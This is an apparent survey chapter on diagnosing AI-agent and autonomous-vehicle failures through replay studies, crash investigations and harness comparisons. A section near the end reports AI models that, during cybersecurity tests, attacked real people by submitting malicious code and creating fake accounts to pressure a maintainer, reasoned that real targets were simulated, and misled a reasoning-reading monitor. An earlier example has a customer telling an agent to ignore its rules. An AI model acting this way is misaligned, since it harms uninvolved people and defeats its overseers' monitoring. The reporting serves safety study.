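The 30% baseline is realistic for some tasks. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collected 62 failed runs in a simulated back office of an online retailer. Thirteen models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. Each proposal's score was the success rate over five continuations with the replacement minus the rate over five with the original action. The paper selected failures that rarely turned into successes when rerun from an early checkpoint, yet unchanged replays from randomly chosen steps succeeded 27.7% of the time.

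Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, proposed replacement actions that led to success in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than with the original actions. Replays with the original actions must therefore have succeeded only about 4.5% of the time from the steps it chose. This baseline evidently depends on where a replay starts, so an engineer can't reuse one step's baseline for another.

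In one of these runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and for each of them four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five without the change. This comparison suggests that the correction may have made things worse, rather than just failing to help. But with only five continuations of each kind, even the difference between 5 successes and 1 is barely distinguishable from chance, and the difference between 0 and 3 is not distinguishable from it. The averages over 62 runs are much more reliable than the result for any single run.

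Unchanged reruns can succeed even more often on mathematics problems. *MASIF* (2026) reports that they rescued 42.1% of failed runs by a group of agents solving school-level problems, and that correcting a suspicious step had no clear additional benefit. But in four of the seven configurations tested, correction rescued substantially more runs than an unchanged rerun.

Restarting can be much less effective on web tasks. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems. Restarting the whole task up to three times fixed only 6.90% of them. A single intervention at a suspicious step, with advice about the apparent problem, fixed 20.15%, while an intervention at a random step without that advice fixed 3.73%. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the advice.

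Luck also affects runs that succeed. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original problem. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they couldn't extract the weather data. On a rerun they answered 30%, based on what they described as general historical patterns, and the grader accepted it.

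### Testing suspected errors

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes possible causes of a failure and tests them. It divides a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, because an agent that changes strategy can make a separate mistake in each attempt. A language model identifies a suspected error in each attempt and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point. The system then reruns the agents from there three times.

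Ma and colleagues count a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeed. They count it as partly confirmed if the agents followed the new instruction and got clearly further without succeeding, and as refuted if the agents mostly followed it but made little or no progress. The remaining results are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the instruction. The table shows the results for web research tasks from AssistantBench and general assistant tasks from GAIA.

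| Tasks | Suspicions tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

The replays confirmed 21% of the suspicions and refuted 20%. In one refuted case, the model had attributed the failure to an agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. In the replay, the agent opened it again as instructed, and the run still failed.

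The confirmed share is hard to interpret because *DoVer* didn't include unchanged reruns. If 30% of those reruns would have succeeded, an edit that had no effect would have met the standard for confirmation 22% of the time, compared with 3% if only 10% would have succeeded. The missing comparison matters most for the set of mathematics problems on which *DoVer* reports its highest success rate, 49% after an edit. In *MASIF*, which used the same type of agent group and problem set, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when rerun unchanged. The two studies may have used different models, but most of *DoVer*'s success on these problems could have come from trying again.

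*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to revise the diagnosis. The method picks a suspected step, applies a correction designed for that diagnosis and replays the run. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the method uses the change as evidence when deciding which step to blame. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to inspect the runs.

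REFLECT corrects a run by inserting a message into the recorded conversation, so the agent might succeed because the message contains useful information rather than because REFLECT chose the right step. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), Lin and colleagues controlled for this with a placebo message and a correction at the wrong step. If a correction works equally well at any step, its success is weak evidence of where the error was.

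### Redoing each step in turn

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats a run as a causal model, in which each part depends on the parts before it. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on everything it has received so far, a tool returns a result, and both become part of the agent's history. The final outcome depends on the whole sequence. An experimenter can intervene in five ways: have the agent choose its action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model for the rest of the run.

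Shah's method for finding the responsible step is based on the first of these. It keeps the earlier actions fixed, has the agent redo one step, and lets it continue many times. The effect of the step is the drop in the probability of failure compared with the original run, which failed.

However, redoing an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later one. In Shah's example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund and then issues the refund. Suppose the agent decides to refund 60% of the time and always carries out its decision. If it redoes the decision, the failure rate drops from 100% to 60%. If it redoes the harmless lookup, the failure rate also drops to 60%, because the agent then makes the decision again. If it redoes only the last step, the failure rate stays at 100%.

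Shah therefore blames the latest step that has an effect when redone, meaning that the effect's confidence interval excludes zero. In this example, the rule correctly selects the decision. But the selected step can depend on the number of replays. If the agent had a 2% chance of backing out when issuing the refund, 20 replays would usually miss it, while several hundred would detect it and shift the blame to the last step. Redoing steps also can't locate an error that the agent always makes. If the customer's message persuaded the agent every time, redoing any step would have no effect, and the engineer would have to change the message to find the problem.

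When two steps interact, Shah divides the responsibility between them with the Shapley value. One synthetic test had an outcome that was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The published total implies that each went wrong 30% of the time when redone. The probability of failure is then 100% with both original errors in place, 30% with one in place and the other step redone, and 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, with both steps redone. Averaging over the two orders, each step's share is

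½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The shares add up to 0.91, the full difference between 100% and 9%. Shah's program estimated them at 0.44 and 0.45, and estimated about zero for a third step that didn't matter. Measuring the steps one at a time would give effects of 0.91 for the first, which also resamples the second, and 0.70 for the second. These add up to 1.61, well above the real difference.

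In the other synthetic test, the second of three steps decided the outcome, and the program identified that step. These tests are good evidence that the calculations work. But they involve only a few steps with known probabilities, so they don't show how well the method finds errors in a real run of 100 steps.

### Two errors in one run

If the label reader reads "Leeds" on a parcel for Leicester and the arm later drops the parcel, each error is independently enough to cause failure, so fixing only one doesn't prevent it. Another parcel fails only if the reader outputs a non-existent address and the shelf chooser accepts it, so fixing either error saves the parcel. The table shows the success rates if no other errors occur.

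| Errors fixed | Either error is enough | Failure needs both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| First only | 0% | 100% |
| Second only | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Correcting only one of the two errors would not have saved the dropped parcel, so the cause is both errors together. An engineer who tests one step at a time would wrongly rule out both the reader and the arm. This is a reason for caution about DoVer's refuted suspicions, since a correct diagnosis looks wrong if a second error also makes the run fail.

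In the example of the non-existent address, each error is a cause in that sense, and a replay can't determine which one is the real cause. Ma and colleagues found that several interventions could each repair the same run, which is one reason they don't grade diagnoses against a single labelled step.

In both cases, the Shapley value gives each error half of the responsibility. The division is fair, but it hides what the engineer most needs to know, which is whether to fix both errors or either one.

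Correcting either of two errors can also make a failed run succeed when the first error caused the second. In the reimbursement example from Fine-MFA, correcting either the misread grade or the resulting allowance would presumably have led to the right amount. To distinguish this case from two separate faults, the engineer can correct the first error and check whether the second disappears. Correcting the grade would also correct the allowance. The shelf chooser has a separate fault, because it would still accept the next non-existent address after the first error was corrected.

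In a real replay, the second error may not happen again. If the robot takes the parcel to a different shelf after the reader is corrected, the arm may grip it differently and not drop it. Correcting the reader alone would then succeed in some replays, and the engineer would have to look at the failed ones to see how often the drop recurred. To test the pair of errors properly, the engineer has to compare all four rows of the table, with enough replays in each.

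### Whether the restored state is the same

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading transcripts isn't enough to attribute an agent's behaviour to its history, because something that often accompanies failures need not cause them. In their analysis of an agent-safety benchmark, 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack through responses from online services. About 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed such attacks, so this high share doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to them. After adjustment for the type of attack and the risky behaviour involved, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for these attacks as for others, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

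The proposed reporting standard has two parts. First, researchers should restore a working state from the middle of the run, change only the part of the history they suspect caused the failure, and compare the continuations with ones from the unedited history. They can instead use a diagnostic method that others have validated with such tests. Second, they should report a replay certificate, which measures how closely an unedited restored run matches the original.

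Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change to the history: correcting its errors, attributing the same text to a different source, replacing it with neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error that didn't occur. Each tests a different explanation. If an agent does badly after 100 steps, for example, correcting its earlier errors tests whether those errors were responsible, while replacing the history with neutral text tests whether its length is enough to cause the problem. These changes affect only what the agent reads. If the robot has already put a parcel on the wrong shelf, correcting the address in its memory doesn't move the parcel. The engineer would have to restart from before the misreading to measure the error's full effect.

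Their second experiment shows why a certificate is necessary. They saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, restored each state five times and ran a fixed script from there. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position of the random number generator, so the copies all had the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Saving that position removed every mismatch.

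The final result never differed, because the script retried until it succeeded. An engineer who only wants to compare success rates may not need an exact replay, as long as the restored runs behave like the original on average. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such mismatches change the behaviour of an AI agent, and haven't carried out the full experiment they propose.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. With the recorded settings, 42 runs reproduced the original text output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 runs did. Most of the extra mismatches without the reset were only in text about when login tokens expired. If text output is ignored, 66 runs matched without the reset and 70 with it.

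Strict matching could still distort a study that keeps only the runs it can reproduce. Under the recorded settings, all 41 runs with at most one login passed all the checks, but none of the 20 runs that used several apps did. Dropping the mismatches would therefore have removed every multi-app failure from the study.

Two reconstructions of a run can pass every check and still behave differently later. Liu and Lu reconstructed one run in two ways, with the same outputs and database contents. The run's 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens in the first version, but the same token every time in the second. When they logged out and then tried to change a playlist with the token from the first login, the change succeeded in the first version and was rejected in the second. An engineer testing a fix from these two starting points could get opposite results.

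Outside a simulation, some states can't be restored. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia's server rejected a request that it had accepted in the original run. An engineer can give the agent recorded responses up to the suspected step, but a corrected agent may then request a page that isn't in the recording. An agent that has emailed a customer or issued a refund can't safely repeat that action 20 times, so the engineer needs a simulated customer and bank. AI models run by an outside provider also introduce variation. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same random seed, the responses differed in all four comparisons, whereas a model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 calls.

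### From a rescue to a repair

Testing one step with 20 corrected and 20 unchanged continuations takes 40 partial runs, so testing every step of a 50-step run takes 2,000, and testing every pair of steps takes 49,000. Labels are therefore still useful for choosing which steps to replay. If an engineer or a model can narrow the run down to three suspect steps, testing them one at a time takes 120 partial runs.

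It also makes sense to start by rerunning the whole task from the beginning. *Before the Fall* compares the probability of failure from different points in a run with the probability from the start. Of 25 failed runs by small agents, 13 had a point after which failure became more likely, and 7 gave unstable results. In the other 5, the agent was already likely to fail at the start, so there was no single wrong step to find.

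The correction that rescues a run is often the right answer supplied by an oracle, so it doesn't show which real repair would work best. For a misread address, the best repair could be a better camera, a retrained reader or an address check. The most effective point to intervene may also not be close to the fault. In the late-delivery example, replacing the email rescued the run, but a rule that made the agent check every order might prevent more failures.

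In one of DoVer's inconclusive cases, the system told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no command for this and scrolled down only one screen. Rewording the instruction could not have fixed this. After studying the failures that their replays couldn't repair, Ma and colleagues added a scrolling command and improved PDF handling. Three previously inconclusive cases could then be solved by changing the instructions.

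An engineer should then test a redesign by running the old and new versions several times each on new tasks. These should include some that the old version usually completes, because a new check that catches misread addresses could also stop the robot from delivering parcels whose correct addresses are missing from its list.

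## Accident and incident investigations

Investigators reconstruct a crash on a public road from recordings, interviews, phone records and company documents, because they can't rerun it repeatedly with one step changed. They usually study a single event that ended badly, so an investigation can't show how often a fault occurs. But the consequences are real, unlike those in simulated driving tests, and the records often cover decisions made outside the software, such as how many people sat in a test car and who checked on them.

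### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its individual parts. Components that each meet their specification can still cause an accident together. Suppose the warehouse robot's label reader is allowed up to six seconds to read a difficult label, and the arm controller lowers the arm if it receives no command for five seconds. Both components pass their tests, but neither specification mentions workers. A worker sees the robot pause over a crumpled label and reaches in to straighten it, and the arm comes down on her hand.

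One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, but the designers hadn't allowed for the effect of the legs' signal on the software.

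Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers, operators, managers and regulators each set limits on what the level below may do, and each needs feedback to know whether those limits hold. An accident means that some necessary limit was missing or nobody enforced it. This claim is difficult to disprove, because an investigator who knows how an accident ended can nearly always find a limit that would have prevented it. It is more useful as a guide to where investigators should look, and its value depends on whether it helps them find causes that they would miss by checking each component.

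### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car recorded how its software classified the woman as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

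| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
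| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so each time it reclassified a woman walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and predicted that they would stay where they were.

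Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, a classification had lasted long enough for the software to use some history, and both times it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Both histories were very short, but the assumed goal was also wrong. According to the NTSB report, the design didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the report says that the software might predict such a crossing for someone it had continually classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

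At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to respond by delaying braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The company added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, which it began to do 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

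The effects of these rules depended on each other. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Stopping would have taken about 27 metres at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Without the delay, the software would therefore have calculated a second earlier that it couldn't prevent the collision, and still wouldn't have braked hard. If Uber had removed only the rule against braking to soften a collision, hard braking would have started 0.2 seconds before impact.

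Even removing both rules would have helped less than one might expect, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph even if the brakes had responded instantly. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which is four times as high, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Testing the three changes one at a time would have shown little benefit from any of them.

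Predicting the pedestrian's path earlier would have helped far more. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the collision. Uber ran this test itself, on software it had redesigned after the crash. Because it had changed several things at once, the simulation can't show which change mattered most.

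### The second braking system and the operator

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software drove. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians.

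This is close to what Leveson describes. Each braking system made some sense on its own, and switching one off resolved a real conflict between them. But Uber's software relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and disabling Volvo's system removed the only automatic protection if the operator missed one.

The operator missed the hazard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. Investigators found that she would have had a clear view of the woman for the last 5.6 seconds. In a later test, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

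The operator had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, which probably made it harder to stay alert. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Managers knew phones were a problem because they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy over the preceding year. Uber's trainers taught operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they met such people routinely, but the software wasn't designed to handle that situation.

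Most of these causes have no place in a division into perception, reasoning and action.

| What happened | Stage | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The software kept reclassifying the woman and never recognised a pedestrian | Perception | Software engineers |
| It ignored her earlier positions and predicted the wrong path | Reasoning | Software engineers |
| It waited a second and then didn't brake hard | Action, or reasoning if the braking rule counts as a decision | Software engineers and the managers who accepted the rule |
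| Volvo's emergency braking was off | None | Uber and Volvo |
| The operator looked down towards her phone | None | The operator and her supervisors |
| Uber used one operator per car and seldom checked recordings | None | Uber's managers |
| Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for such tests | None | The state government |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. This is closer to blaming the last missed check than the earliest error, which was in perception. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight. The software appears in the findings mainly as a known limitation that Uber should have managed better.

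That emphasis is reasonable for experimental software, which everyone expects to make mistakes. It would be much less reasonable for a robotaxi without an operator, even though the software could make the same errors. Engineers deciding what to repair should therefore not read the probable cause as a ranking of components. Better prediction, working emergency braking or an attentive operator could each probably have saved the woman's life.

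Uber's earlier crash record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Those incidents would have raised concern about rear-end collisions. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

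On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph. It then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent concluded the software had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the collision. The software's crucial mistake was classifying the collision as a side impact, which made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

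Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from the same analysis: the software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. The third error matters because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb and had little reason to move. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track her.

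All three are errors of perception. The later stages responded correctly to the information they received. Pulling over after a minor side impact clears the road for other traffic, and the car carried out the manoeuvre as planned. The same behaviour would have passed both a test that gave the planner a genuine side impact and a test of steering and speed control.

Besides better perception, another possible remedy was a rule that kept the car still until it had accounted for everyone nearby. The software had been tracking a pedestrian before the collision but was no longer tracking her afterward, and under such a rule, her disappearance would have been a reason to stop. The rule would sometimes leave cars blocking traffic unnecessarily, and Cruise already had a reputation for stranded vehicles. Engineers who choose between pulling over and stopping have to weigh those delays against a rare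 but terrible mistake, and they can't settle that choice with a detector score.

The investigation also covered Cruise's conduct. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one of the department's stated reasons was that it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the firm's report criticised Cruise's leadership.

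This review was less independent than the one in Tempe. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but none at General Motors. The published version of Exponent's analysis is also partly redacted. The second-by-second account of the car's behaviour is probably reliable, since it relies on recorded data and is unflattering to the company that paid for it. The review is probably less reliable on how far up the organisation the causes went.

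### A good average and a recurring fault

Investigations start from events that went wrong, so they can make a safe fleet look dangerous. Fleet statistics correct for this by counting all the miles driven. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's September 2026 calculation that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles.

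The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they crashed 1.28 times per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). If Waymo moved cars from San Francisco to Phoenix, its overall figure would improve even if the software stayed the same.

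On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

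The statistics and California's decision are compatible. Entering a closed road without hitting anything doesn't count as an injury crash, however dangerous it was. Rare situations that do cause injuries barely change the average. Suppose Waymo's cars met a confusing construction closure once per million miles and mishandled one in ten, and one in ten of those mistakes injured someone. Over 270 million miles, that would add about three injury crashes to the 185, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81.7%.

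Such a fault still deserves attention, because all the cars run similar software. One human driver may misread a set of traffic cones while the next understands them, but a fleet can repeat the same mistake wherever the cones look similar. The risk to people working behind those cones could be much higher than average. However, a fault that recurs in recognisable situations is easier to reproduce, so engineers can test a repair. Investigators can identify the situation to reproduce, and engineers can use the fleet's mileage to estimate how often it comes up.

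Crash counts can also leave out how a crash unfolded. The Cruise accident would have counted as one injury crash whether or not the car had moved after hitting the woman.

### AI agents that attacked real targets during tests

Investigators can often replay an AI agent's run with different facts, unlike a road crash. Two investigations in 2026 did this after AI models attacked real people and companies during cybersecurity tests.

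The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access and turned off some safety filters to see their full abilities. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

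In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated, which looks like an error about its surroundings. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would correct this. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

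The added information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. With about four additions, the model said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition was therefore much more effective than facts from which the model could have inferred it, though three violations in 25 runs is still a lot for an unambiguous instruction.

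A test made up only of questions would have given this model a good score for judgement. The score would have correctly reflected the model's ability to recognise the harm when asked, but nobody asked during the task. Among the models that attacked in this experiment, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it without writing that down.

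The task also seems to have distorted the judgements the models did make. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence didn't support this. It sometimes inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion encouraged it, but had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

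In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and it found the same pattern. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. When Anthropic showed individual results from Mythos 5's incident to separate copies of the model, the copies were much more likely than the original had been to take them as signs of a real system. An evaluator who tested perception on those isolated results would have overestimated how well the model understood its situation during the original long run.

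In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Those statements were misleading about what needed to be fixed, and Anthropic later concluded that it shouldn't have made strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The two investigations differ on how much evidence it takes to stop the model. In Anthropic's reruns, making the surroundings look more real had little effect, but unambiguous evidence made Mythos 5 stop. In AISI's reruns, even direct statements that the target was real failed to stop it. The two investigations covered different incidents and made different edits, and the model may find statements in a summary less convincing than something it observes itself. In some runs, it treated the added statements as contradictory. AISI's results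 therefore show only that supplying correct information in this form wasn't enough, not that correct beliefs would make no difference.

Other models raise a similar problem. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued the attack in circumstances where the models said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. A score for judgement can therefore vary with the question even when the model and the situation stay the same.

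Behaviour scores also need interpretation. In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If those reasons are genuine, GPT-5.5 might attack once the obstacles are gone. Opus 5.5 also more often suspected that its conduct was being tested, so its perfect score may not carry over to real work. Astra's poor score may not carry over either, because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results it received were fabricated.

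An evaluator could get closer to real use by interrupting a long task at several points, asking the model about its next action, and letting an undisturbed copy of the same run continue. That would show when the model's answers begin to diverge from its actions. The copy is necessary because the question itself might prompt the model to stop.

The models' judgement was only one cause of these incidents. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions never specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the company believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the failures at different organisations had little in common except that nobody was monitoring the agents.

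A monitor that relies on what the model writes can be misled by it. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records of its three main incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

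## Counting the software and the user as part of the system

Investigators of the Tempe crash examined the operator and her supervisors as well as Uber's software. Evaluators who test an AI system before any accident also have to decide how much to include. They can test the model alone, the model with its software harness, or the model, harness and users together.

Whether a result is system-level or component-level depends on where the system's boundary is. The share of parcels that reach the right shelf is a system-level score for the warehouse robot's engineers, but a component-level score for the manager, who also employs people to load the robot and pack the vans. A new robot that places a larger share of parcels correctly but takes twice as long to load could reduce the number that leave the warehouse each day.

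### One model in several harnesses

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and compared harnesses for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They found that on one set of web tasks, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI models did better with one called SeeAct. An evaluator who used only one of these harnesses would have favoured one company's models.

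Harnesses designed for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose harness running the same model. They won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 11 of 12 on a small set of software repairs. The general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24. Kapoor and colleagues also report a ninefold difference in cost between two web agents whose accuracy differed by two percentage points, but those agents used different models too, so the harness may not explain the difference.

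The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team had just published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard when the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists a score of 77.78% for this combination. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team spent three days checking Carlini's results and then declared the benchmark solved. The harness was only part of the reason, because the team also corrected some grading errors.

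*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar cases. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. The paper argues that such a score is well defined only as a property of the complete agent. Experiments that run every model in every harness on the same tasks give a fairer picture, because people who collect examples to support an argument tend to pick striking ones.

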